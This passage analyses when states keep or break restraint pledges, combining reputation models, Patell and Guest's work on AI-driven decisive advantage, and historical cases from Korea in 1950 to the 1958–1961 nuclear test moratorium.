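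Concern for reputation can discourage honest disclosure. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), a decision-maker suspects that an adviser may be biased towards one recommendation. An unbiased adviser who makes that recommendation damages her reputation even if she turns out to be right, because biased advisers make it more often. If she cares enough about influencing later decisions, she will avoid making it even when it is right, and her advice becomes worthless. A government that finds an unauthorised project in one of its own laboratories is in a similar position. It may prefer to close the project without disclosing it, because governments that break their pledges have more to admit and an admission could make it look like one of them.

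### Late discovery

If others discover a breach L periods after it happens, the loss is smaller in today's terms by a factor of the discount factor δ multiplied by itself L times. The condition becomes

g ≤ d·δᴸ·V.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty delayed by 17 periods counts only about a sixth as much as an immediate one. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975, and Russia admitted 17 years later, in 1992, that the Soviet Union had broken it.

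The table shows how the largest gain a government would resist changes as conditions get worse. It holds V fixed, which overstates the restraining effect of reputation, because false accusations would also lower V.

| What other governments learn | Two-period penalty | Ten-period penalty |
|---|---|---|
| They always discover a breach at once | 17.1 | 58.6 |
| They discover half of all breaches, at once | 8.6 | 29.3 |
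| The same, with a 10% chance of a false accusation | 6.8 | 23.4 |
| The same, with all verdicts 17 periods late | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Real breaches 17 periods late, but false accusations at once | None | None |

In the last row, a government that keeps its pledge has a 10 percent chance of an immediate penalty of V. A government that breaks its pledge has a 50 percent chance of a penalty that has shrunk to a sixth of V, an expected loss of about 8 percent of V. Keeping the pledge therefore has the larger expected loss, even if there is nothing to gain by cheating.

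If a long-running programme has a 5 percent risk of exposure in each period, it will almost certainly be discovered eventually. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.05/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 34 percent of V. For the ten-period penalty, that is about 20, rising to 31 if the risk is 10 percent each period. Almost certain discovery at an unknown date may therefore deter less than an even chance of immediate discovery.

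Delay weakens the penalty even more if the record belongs to the leader, since few leaders stay in office for 17 years.

### Why a state may be caught without paying

In all these conditions, d is the chance of a discovery that makes other governments stop believing a government that cheats. This can be much lower than the chance that somebody detects the breach. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that some government detects it, a 50 percent chance that this government then tells others, and a 70 percent chance that they accept the evidence. Multiplying these gives a d of 21 percent. With the ten-period penalty, lowering d from 60 to 21 percent reduces the largest gain that the government would resist from 35 to 12.

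Vague or narrow wording is one reason others may not accept evidence that a pledge was broken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about AI, gives the example of a 2014 US bill that would have required presidents to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. The bill defined this as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so a president could launch one and still claim to have followed the rule. Denial is also easier when a technology has civilian uses. Vaccine production uses much of the same equipment as work on biological weapons, so a government can say that the equipment was for vaccines.

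A government that detects a breach may also prefer to hide it. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, model an enforcer that can see whether state A has broken a rule, while state B cannot. If the enforcer reveals a breach, A can return to compliance and be forgiven, or continue the breach and be punished. B then knows of the breach and decides whether to break the rule too.

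Carnegie and Carson describe two ways in which publicizing state A's breach of a rule can lead state B to break it too. In the pessimism mechanism, B may conclude that breaches are common and that it would lose less respect by breaking the rule than it had thought. In the threat mechanism, B feels endangered by A's breach and arms in response. An enforcer that doubts it can make A comply may therefore do better by staying silent.

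Using declassified documents, they find that American leaders followed this pattern on nuclear weapons. The leaders hid other states' violations when they thought that a programme was irreversible and that news of it would lead more states to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other governments and to organise punishment. Would-be cheats who understand this policy have a reason to hurry, because the enforcer is most likely to keep quiet about a programme that can no longer be reversed.

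States also keep quiet about violations to protect their intelligence sources. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal others' violations but fear exposing how they learned of them. Carnegie and Carson's book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), weighs the benefit of incriminating a violator against the harm done when the violator adapts, for example by changing its communications, moving a facility or arresting an informant. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act together against Pakistan, but withheld the information.

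In 1962 the United States made public its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The pictures damaged Moscow's credibility by showing that it had broken a pledge not to place offensive weapons there. They also exposed American intelligence methods. The CIA complained in a memorandum of March 1963 that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

A spy may also stay silent to learn more. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy with secret information waits to use it so as to seem ignorant, and the target then acts more openly. During that wait, a target that is cheating has been detected but goes unpunished.

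Carnegie and Carson suggest that international organisations can ease the problem by keeping secrets well. A government can give intelligence in confidence to an inspectorate, which can analyse it and act on it without releasing it. If the inspectorate sends its own staff to the right building, it can announce what they find without mentioning the original source. The announcement is essential for reputation because other governments would otherwise have only the accuser's word. An accusation is also a diplomatic statement, and a government that refuses to show its evidence has to rely on its own reputation for honesty.

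### Honest until the stakes are high

A government can also choose when to cheat. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only conduct can show that the person is reliable, so a speaker becomes credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful. This gives even an ill-disposed speaker a reason to tell the truth for a time, but at some point it may be in the speaker's interest to "cash in" on the trust. As Morris describes the result, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

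Suppose V is 59, detection is certain, and a government with no scruples has successive chances to cheat worth 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. It keeps its word the first four times and breaks it the fifth, when the gain first exceeds V. Until then, its record is identical to that of a government that would never cheat.

A clean record is still some evidence of sincerity, because some insincere governments cheat early. If observers begin by thinking a government is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and 30 percent of insincere governments would have cheated by now, a clean record raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to 59 percent. But a record of keeping four small promises is much weaker evidence that a government will keep a promise when breaking it would bring a larger gain than breaking all four.

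Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studies the same problem for double agents, cracked codes and other means of deception that a state may lose once it uses them. The state must decide whether to use one now or save it for something more important. In his main model, the best rule is to wait for an occasion that meets a certain threshold of importance and then act.

Axelrod illustrates the rule with a dice game in which the player pays for each roll and can cash in only once. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the chosen roll pays $3 per spot. On average, a player who takes the first roll earns $7, one who waits for a three or better earns $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. A deceiver therefore need not wait for the highest possible stakes. Axelrod also thinks leaders are likely to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just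 when the stakes become large.

Axelrod notes in a footnote that negotiators can sometimes divide a withdrawal or disarmament agreement into stages of roughly equal importance, so that there is never a moment when a sudden breach is worthwhile. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reaches a different answer for a model in which an adviser repeatedly informs a decision-maker who may secretly have different aims from the adviser. Once the decision-maker acts on those aims, the adviser stops giving useful information.

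When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and multiplies the stakes each period by four times the square of the bias. The prospect of bigger decisions later gives a biased decision-maker a reason to behave well now. With a bias of 1 and four periods, the stakes are about 1, 5, 19 and 75 percent of the total. In the last period there are no later decisions to protect, so a decision-maker who is still hiding a bias acts on it, with three-quarters of the total at stake. This arrangement is a sensible way to get value from a long relationship with a partner of uncertain motives, but Axelrod's equal stages are better for preventing one disastrous breach, provided that the stakes can be divided.

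### A prize that ends the game

Some stakes cannot be divided, such as a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. Some writers on AI think the first country to build very powerful systems could gain one. Patell and Guest consider this far from clear, partly because the holder would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a bearable level. But a large enough prize can be tempting even when it is unlikely.

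Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and credibility is worth 10 a period. A government that breaks its pledge by secretly pursuing the prize has a 2 percent chance of getting it, so the attempt is worth 0.02 × 1,000, or 20. With a two-period penalty, V is about 17, so the government gains by cheating even if it is certain to be caught at once.

Longer penalties help, but they need good detection. The table gives the chance of success above which a government would break its pledge.

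| Length of disbelief | V | Detection certain | Detection chance one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 17 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Ten periods | 59 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Forever | 90 | 9.0% | 1.8% |

Ten periods of disbelief are enough to deter an attempt with a 2 percent chance of success if detection is certain, but even permanent disbelief is not enough if the chance of detection is one in five. The chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile is slightly lower than these calculations imply, since a government that wins the prize may never face the penalty.

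A government that wants no advantage for itself may still break its pledge for fear that a rival will win first. If it thinks a secret programme would reduce the rival's chance of doing so by two percentage points, and it values preventing that at 1,000, cheating is worth 20, the same as for a government driven by ambition.

Patell and Guest study a later decision, when the United States has acquired such an advantage and has promised not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling" them. Everyone would notice if it broke this promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would still face much of a penalty. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and a state that dominated the others might care much less about how they treated it afterwards. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially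 if the country benefited. Patell and Guest think the United States would still have some reason to keep its promise, because ruling as a tyrant could be less attractive than being admired for sharing prosperity, but that this would probably not be enough on its own.

They identify two problems that make a state's present conduct a poor guide to what it would do with such an advantage. The *power shift problem* is that incentives that look strong today may be trivial to a much more powerful state. For instance, a country that AI had made enormously rich might easily afford to lose a sum that now seems vast. The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once dominance is within reach.

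The formal model has two states. State A is on its way to a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive, but state B cannot tell which. A publicly commits not to trample B and will lose m if it does. B then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If A later tramples B, B loses more than c. A restrained A gains nothing by trampling B, while an aggressive A makes a large gain but loses m.

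An aggressive A will hold back only if m is at least as large as the gain. If m is smaller, B learns nothing from the commitment, because an aggressive A will also make it, avoid the war and break its word later. In the numerical example, the gain is 1,000 and A would lose at most 90 if it were never believed again, so the damage to its reputation is less than a tenth of the loss needed to make it hold back.

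Making a large sacrifice in advance does not solve the problem. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it will make any sacrifice a restrained state would make. The penalty has to fall only on a state that breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing something valuable in escrow, perhaps by housing many American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. This would replace a penalty that depends on others' continued distrust with a material one. The penalty would still have to be as large as the gain from a breach, and a dominant state might be able to take the chips back by force.

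Reassurance is harder if A's intentions can change, even when m is large enough at first. Suppose a restrained A might become an aggressive one that nothing holds back. B waits only if the probability of that change is at most c, its loss from a preventive war, divided by its loss if A tramples it. If B would lose 100 in a preventive war and 1,000 if trampled, it will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent.

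Patell and Guest reply to the pessimistic results by arguing that real rivals would be uncertain. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one against it. It might also expect to catch up, so that American restraint would only have to be temporary. Each doubt lowers the reassurance needed to prevent a war. If B puts the chances of the three possibilities it doubts at 30, 50 and 40 percent, the risk of being trampled is 6 percent. B will tolerate a 10 percent risk, so it does not attack.

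The reply works for preventive war because war is very damaging. It works less well for pledges not to build, because a state loses much less by breaking one. With the same numbers, a 6 percent risk of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 60. If B had promised not to build powerful AI itself, and a secret programme would remove a third of that risk, breaking the promise would be worth 20 to B. That is more than the two-period penalty B would face even if others were certain to find out. B could therefore be reassured enough not to attack and still have good reason to cheat.

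## Crisis threats in history

Past crises are a natural place to look for the effect Sartori describes, because rivals sometimes challenge threats and governments later open some of their files. *Deterrence by Diplomacy* uses China's failure to keep American troops out of North Korea in 1950 as its historical case.

### China's warnings over Korea

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalists retreated to Taiwan, and the new Communist government repeatedly promised to take the island. President Truman said in January 1950 that the United States would not interfere. When North Korea invaded South Korea that June, he reversed himself and sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait between Taiwan and the mainland. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, called this aggression and declared that China would still liberate Taiwan, but no invasion came. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, a book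 on military coercion, reports that Mao Zedong had already postponed the invasion until 1951 when the Korean War began. Mao shelved it indefinitely on 11 August 1950.

The United States at first meant only to push the North Koreans back across the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. On 11 September Truman approved a policy that let General MacArthur, the United Nations commander, pursue them further north, provided that no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered North Korea and that neither government had announced it would enter or threatened to resist. Four days later MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines. The North Korean army collapsed, and officials in Washington began to think of uniting Korea by force.

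Most of China's warnings came after the landing. Around 20 September Zhou told K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Peking, that China would stay out unless a world war broke out. By the end of the month he had said publicly that China would not "supinely tolerate" an invasion of its neighbour. South Korean troops crossed the parallel on 1 October. On 3 October Zhou told Panikkar that China would intervene if American troops crossed too, though not if only South Koreans did.

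Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, discussed the message with British diplomats the next day. He conceded some risk, but said the Chinese were taking none, since they could disavow a private talk. He said that if they wanted to join the "poker game", they would have to put more on the table. American troops crossed the parallel on 7 October. Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to carry on even if he met Chinese forces, provided he saw a reasonable chance of success.

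Chinese troops began crossing into Korea in mid-October 1950, moving at night and hiding by day. In late November American intelligence thought there were at most about 70,000 of them. There were more than 300,000, and they drove MacArthur's army back into South Korea.

Sartori argues that China's threats were clear and that American leaders understood them but wrongly took them for bluffs. She attributes this mistake to China's threats over Taiwan that summer. China had not carried them out, so it had little credibility when it made a sincere and important threat in the autumn.

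Taiwan is an awkward example of a bluff, however, because Mao did want to invade and an American fleet stood in his way. American officials knew this. They could have concluded that China's word was unreliable, that its leaders lacked nerve, or that it was too weak to take on the United States. Any of these conclusions would have led them to discount the October warning, but only the first is a reputation for dishonesty. To isolate the effect of that reputation, we would need to know whether they would have believed the warning more if China had said nothing about Taiwan that summer and still not invaded.

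The case also fits Sartori's model imperfectly, because only defenders acquire a record in that model, and China was threatening to take Taiwan, which it did not hold.

### Other reasons to disbelieve China

Slantchev thinks China's warnings were vague because its leaders had not decided what to do. Much of the dispute concerns a telegram in the Chinese archives, dated 2 October, in which Mao tells Stalin that China will enter the war. The Russian archives hold a different message, in which the Soviet ambassador reports Mao as saying that China would not intervene because the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was too divided. Slantchev concludes that Mao never sent the Chinese version. Mao won the Politburo over only on 5 October. A week later the Politburo suspended the order to cross into Korea, after Stalin had withdrawn a promise of air support, and Mao made his final decision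 on 13 October.

If that is right, on 3 October Zhou threatened something his government had not yet agreed to do. His exception for South Korean troops, who had already crossed, let China wait without visibly breaking its word. Using Panikkar as the messenger also left room for retreat, because many Western officials thought him too friendly to Peking to be reliable. Zhou had protested to the United Nations about American air raids on Manchuria, but he did not take this warning there.

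Sartori's model assumes that every state knows how much an issue is worth to it before it says anything, so it does not cover a government that, like Zhou's, has not made up its mind. Such a government can neither bluff nor tell the truth about its intentions. Zhou could honestly have said "we may well fight", but that is a much weaker deterrent.

Slantchev thinks China could have stopped the Americans at the parallel by openly deploying troops, though its verbal warnings failed. He puts his own estimates of the two sides' interests, costs and forces into a model of military threats. In the model, if China had openly sent an army into North Korea soon after Inchon, with about 1.6 troops for every UN soldier, the Americans would have stopped at the parallel with a probability above 80 percent. By early October China had about 1.7 troops for every UN soldier, but the probability would have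 been at most 15 to 20 percent, even if China had revealed its full strength.

The troop ratio therefore cannot explain the drop. Slantchev also assumes that by October the Americans had come to believe China cared less about Korea, and that stopping would have hurt Truman more politically. The first assumption is very close to the disbelief that Sartori tries to explain. Slantchev bases it on China's failure to intervene while the North Korean army was collapsing, when intervention would have helped most. He chose the case to illustrate his model, not to test it.

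He also argues that by October the United States was ready to fight China for a united Korea, so even a believable threat would have failed. The order of 9 October supports him, but a government that thinks Chinese entry unlikely can give such an order without being ready for war with China. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that China could get no more than 60,000 men across the river, and that if they tried there would be "the greatest slaughter". The instructions in force when Zhou's warning arrived barred MacArthur from going north if China had threatened to enter, so if Washington had believed Zhou, its own rules would have required a halt. These instructions are the best evidence that credibility mattered, whatever the reason China lacked it.

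Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, emphasizes Mao's revolutionary aims more than the security of China's border, and he has argued elsewhere that nothing could have kept China out of the war. If so, a believable warning might have stopped the Americans at the 38th parallel, but China would still have entered the war. Slantchev replies that Chen's evidence for an early decision is the telegram that Mao apparently never sent, and that nearly all historians think China would have stayed out if the Americans had not crossed the parallel.

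Another explanation, from *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War* (Mercer 2013), is that where deception is possible, even rational people judge a signal partly by what they feel, and treat the feeling as evidence. American officials were sure they had no designs on China, assumed the Chinese could see this, and so thought China had only a moderate interest in Korea. They interpreted China's warnings as an attempt to win concessions on Taiwan and China's seat at the United Nations.

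The Chinese had good reason to see things differently, because Truman had broken his January promise about Taiwan within six months. That may explain China's doubts about American assurances at least as well as Taiwan explains American doubts about Chinese threats.

American files could help decide between these explanations. If Sartori is right, the files should show officials citing the Taiwan threats when they dismissed the October warning, and trusting Chinese statements more in the spring than in the autumn. The officials Slantchev quotes gave other reasons for dismissing the warning, including Panikkar's unreliability, China's failure to win the UN seat, and its need to rebuild its economy and army. Acheson's poker remark is a complaint about cheap talk, and he could have made it about a government with a spotless record. This evidence is only suggestive, because Slantchev is arguing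 against Sartori and officials seldom write down a distrust they all share.

A bigger problem for Sartori's reading is that people who knew the same record disagreed, whereas in her model every state ignores a government that has been caught bluffing. O. Edmund Clubb, a China specialist in the State Department, wrote on 4 October that it was not safe to regard Zhou's warning as a bluff. The Indian and Dutch governments were alarmed, while the British, Belgians and Swiss were doubtful. Mercer's argument fits this disagreement better, but testing it would require knowing how each of these officials felt about China before the warning.

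The best evidence for Chen's view would be Chinese plans for what to do if the Americans stopped at the parallel. Slantchev's view depends on how Washington would have responded to an early, open deployment, which China never made.

### India in 1962 and Russia before 1914

Sartori's argument might also explain two other wars that followed disbelieved threats. The first was fought over Aksai Chin, a high plateau that China held and India also claimed. China had built a strategic road through it. From late 1961 the Indian prime minister, Nehru, had troops set up posts among the Chinese positions, expecting the Chinese to leave rather than fight. According to Slantchev, Chinese soldiers advanced on one post in the spring of 1962 and then withdrew, and they repeatedly threatened another, at Galwan, without attacking it. Nehru's government grew bolder and allowed its troops to fire if the Chinese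 came dangerously close. In September China warned that anyone who plays with fire will be consumed by it. On 20 October it attacked and quickly routed the Indian army. A month later it declared a ceasefire and withdrew from the land it had overrun.

The sequence fits Sartori's argument, since idle threats in the summer preceded disbelief in the autumn. But all the threats concerned one border, and Nehru could simply have concluded from Galwan that China did not care enough about these mountains to fight for them. China's repeated offers to negotiate also suggested this. Its general record should have worried him, because India's own ambassador had carried Zhou's warning in 1950 and China had then gone to war with the United States.

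Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908. Russia supported Serbia's protests but backed down in 1909 under German pressure. In July 1914 German leaders dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster, perhaps because of that earlier retreat.

Events in December 1912 complicate the story. On 4 December the British foreign secretary, Grey, told the German ambassador that Russia could not bear a second humiliation like the one over Bosnia and would fight for Serbia. According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the Kaiser then summoned his top generals and admirals. They decided to withdraw the support they had promised Austria and to put off any general war until Germany had a larger army and a canal wide enough for its biggest battleships. German leaders thus acted on a warning about Russia less than four years after Russia had backed down. It may have helped that the warning came from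 Britain. Grey's reasoning was also the opposite of Sartori's, because he thought Russia was less likely to give way again after doing so once.

*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) describes the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, as taking a "calculated risk" in the summer of 1914. He feared the growth of Russian power and backed an Austrian war on Serbia, accepting that it might lead to a continental war. A leader may take such a gamble even if he thinks it quite possible that a rival state means what it says.

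Korea and these two crises would be a small sample even if someone had drawn them at random. In the solved example of her model, 69 percent of challengers attack after a threat from a defender with a reputation for honesty, and 91 percent attack after a threat from one whom others have recently caught bluffing. If we began by thinking it equally likely that past bluffs matter and that they make no difference, one disbelieved threat by a known bluffer would raise the probability that they matter from 50 to 57 percent, and three would raise it to about 70 percent.

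But in all these cases a war followed a disbelieved threat, and two of them concern the same country. If a researcher picks cases because the threats failed, the failures themselves are not evidence, and the argument depends entirely on documents that explain why leaders did not believe the threats. A fair sample would also include known bluffers whom others continued to believe.

### The case against reputation

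In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined whether leaders keep believing a rival's threats after it has backed down. He studied how German leaders judged Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, and how Western officials judged the Soviet Union during the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that they seldom argued from a rival's past retreats and mostly asked what forces it had and how much it had at stake. Hitler did tell his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were little worms, but Press thinks the military balance mattered more to German decisions. According to his theory, which he calls the "current calculus", people believe a threat when the state making it has enough at stake and could carry it out without unacceptable losses.

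Mercer's *Reputation and international politics* reached a similar conclusion from crises before the First World War, using a theory from social psychology. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. If a rival stands firm, we call it stubborn. If it gives way, we say its army was not ready, and we do not expect it to give way next time. If an ally gives way, we blame its character, and if it stands firm, we think it only did what it had to. A state's rivals will therefore rarely think it weak because it backed down, and its allies will rarely give it credit for standing firm. Mercer concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for.

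Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that asking only whether reputation makes threats succeed is too narrow, and they cite research that has found various kinds of reputation, including reputations for honesty.

Most of the evidence Press and Mercer collected concerns resolve. Sartori could accept nearly all of it, because in her theory a state that gives way without having threatened to fight does not damage its reputation for honesty. A historian who counts every retreat will find a weaker effect on credibility than one who counts only retreats that broke a threat.

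The Berlin crises are hard to reconcile with the theory that diplomatic statements are credible because of a reputation for honesty. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, or he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany. The deadline passed and he did nothing. He set another in June 1961 and dropped it in October. Yet Press found that Western officials took Soviet threats more seriously over these years, as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

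If Taiwan counts as evidence for Sartori's argument, Berlin has to count against it. A defender could answer that Khrushchev was the challenger over Berlin and that her model does not penalise challengers for empty threats, but China was also the challenger over Taiwan.

A better answer is that officials can fear a threat without believing the person who makes it. In Sartori's solved example, a war costs 0.4, and a challenger who faces a defender with no credibility sees a one-in-five chance of a fight. Only 9 percent of challengers hold back. If a war cost 4 and the chance of a fight stayed the same, 89 percent would hold back. The defenders in her model would never choose to fight at that cost, so the risk would have to come from accident or miscalculation. Press's evidence is therefore compatible with a reputation for honesty, but it suggests that such a reputation adds little when a war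 would be catastrophic.

Mercer's theory, which he developed for resolve, has a different implication for honesty. When a rival is caught bluffing, others dislike the lie but welcome the retreat, so it is unclear what they will conclude. Rivals should attribute a broken pledge of restraint, which is unwelcome, to bad character, and a kept one, which is welcome, to circumstances such as a shortage of money or engineers. An adversary could therefore lose a reputation for honesty but hardly ever earn one. A government that expects no credit for keeping its word has less to lose by breaking it, so its V would be small from the start.

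### Bluffs that nobody called

Historians can follow a decision from day to day and read the reasons officials gave one another, which is how we know that Acheson thought a private message was too easy to send to be believed. They can also show what a theory leaves out, such as a government that makes a threat before it has decided whether to act. They cannot easily tell how often a reputation affected the outcome, because they mostly study threats that failed. When a threat works, there may be no crisis to study.

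Successful bluffs are the hardest to find, because the rival that gave way does not learn that it was deceived and other governments see only a threat that worked. In Sartori's solved example, 44 percent of the threats that deter a challenger are bluffs. Only the bluffing government's own papers could expose one, if someone recorded the truth and a later government released it. Released papers may also mislead historians, as Mao's telegram of 2 October did for years.

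## Restraint pledges in history that were later broken

States break restraint pledges in different ways. In a *secret breach*, a state keeps promising restraint while doing what it promised not to do. In an *open withdrawal*, it announces that it will no longer keep the pledge. In a *disputed breach*, others accuse it of breaking its word, and it either denies the act or says the pledge did not forbid it.

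The Soviet Union openly withdrew from a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961, and for 17 years it secretly violated the treaty banning biological weapons. The United States accuses China of breaking two promises that Xi Jinping made in Washington on the same day in September 2015. China disputes both charges.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the West did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty,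 1958-1963*, 2003).

President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He repeated those words on 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), because the Soviet Union had tested twice after the talks opened. He said this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

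The Soviet Union made its clearest pledge on 28 August 1959. According to the text in *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, it had "resolved not to resume nuclear explosions" and would be free of the pledge only if the Western powers resumed theirs. By the end of that year the American commitment was weaker. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said that the United States would be free to test from the end of December but would announce any resumption in advance.

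In June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing as soon as the United States did. On 10 July, as Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *An unearthly spectacle*, he told his nuclear scientists that tests would begin again that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that the tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The Soviet government announced the resumption on 30 August and exploded a bomb on 1 September.

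Khrushchev's 1959 pledge may well have been sincere, since he kept it for two years. The assurance he gave in June 1961 is more suspect, because he had decided to test within three weeks. Other governments could not see when he had changed his mind, so they had little reason to treat an abandoned promise more kindly than an insincere one.

American intelligence learned of the Soviet announcement that testing would resume shortly before it was broadcast, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Two days later, an American monitoring network detected the first test at once, and the White House announced it while Moscow was still silent, *Time* magazine reported that week. Nobody had been as certain about the preparations, which President Kennedy later said had gone on in secret for many months.

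### What the Soviet Union gained and lost

Kennedy described what the Soviet Union had gained from its tests in a broadcast of 2 March 1962, which the White House published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). The Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, over half of them to develop new weapons. Fourteen had a force of at least a megaton (a million tons of TNT), which brought the Soviet total of such tests to 30. The United States had carried out 20 before the moratorium. Kennedy did not think the series had given the Soviet Union superiority, but he feared the next one might.

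The United States tested underground within about two weeks of the Soviet Union breaking the moratorium, but it did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. For nearly eight months, the Soviet Union was therefore the only one of the two testing large weapons. Khrushchev had said in 1960 that any country that broke the moratorium could expect others to follow. Fear that a rival would resume testing probably did more than concern for his reputation to make him keep his promise as long as he did.

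The Soviet government said that the West had forced it to resume nuclear testing, citing pressure from NATO, the arming of West Germany and France's nuclear tests, which had begun in 1960. France is a Western power, but it had never promised to refrain from testing and had no earlier tests to "resume". The Soviet Union had also waited some 18 months after the first French explosion. Its negotiator at Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, later said more plainly that the United States was ahead in weapons and the Soviet Union could not let it stay there.

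The American record was also imperfect. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between rivals, mentions extremely low-yield tests during the moratorium that violated at least its spirit. Few people outside the American weapons laboratories that conducted such experiments knew about them.

Many governments reacted angrily. Leaders of 24 countries outside the two blocs were meeting in Belgrade at the time, and even the most cautious of them criticised Moscow. India had said in July that any state that resumed testing would be chiefly to blame for the consequences. Stevenson (1961), in his *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, suggested that Kennedy ask India's prime minister, Nehru, whether he still stood by this. Only weeks after the Soviet tests began, India proposed that the UN General Assembly call for another uninspected halt to all testing.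 India was ready to rely on the same kind of promise again, whereas in Sartori's model every state ignores a proven bluffer.

In *Nuclear Test* (1961), a statement to parliament on 13 September, Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, said that the past few days had shown how much faith others could place in "assurances of this kind". He expected the Soviet Union to offer another unconditional halt to testing as soon as it had finished its tests.

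Kennedy's reaction was more selective than either. On 3 September, two days after the first Soviet explosion, he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, with no new controls. They could detect such tests from outside Soviet territory, so they did not need to trust him. Khrushchev refused. According to a chronology in the ICAAD archive of nuclear documents, he called it a "dishonest deal" that would let the West go on improving its weapons underground.

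Nobody could reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes. Before the breach, the United States had been willing to accept a promise without proof, and in March 1961 it proposed a three-year moratorium on these tests while scientists worked on better methods of detection. After the breach, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise any restraint before a treaty was in place, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records. Kennedy said in his March 1962 broadcast that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In January 1963, he postponed some underground tests during talks but ruled out another indefinite halt (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963).

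This is strong evidence that a broken pledge changed what a rival would accept, although not all of Kennedy's reasons were about honesty. He also argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for years to carry out tests that might never happen, so a moratorium would always favour a government that could prepare in secret. That argument would apply however honest the Soviet Union had been.

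The evidence that the breach made the Americans want more inspection is weaker. Western governments had been asking for an inspection system since July 1957, more than four years earlier. The United States had wanted 20 on-site inspections a year, and in March 1961 it proposed 12 to 20, depending on the number of suspicious tremors. By the end of 1962 it was offering eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. If distrust had been the main reason for inspection, the number should have risen after September 1961. It seems to have depended more on how well scientists thought they could detect explosions.

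Refusing inspectors does not prove that a state intends to cheat. Khrushchev, for example, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

### A test ban kept without inspectors

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Two months earlier, in a speech at American University, Kennedy had promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, but said this was no substitute for a treaty.

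The three governments that negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty have broadly kept their pledge. France and China, which did not sign, went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The signatories' underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and American officials regarded some Soviet leaks as "technical violations". According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both superpowers public criticism for such leaks. Both had reason to keep quiet about small breaches because both were committing them.

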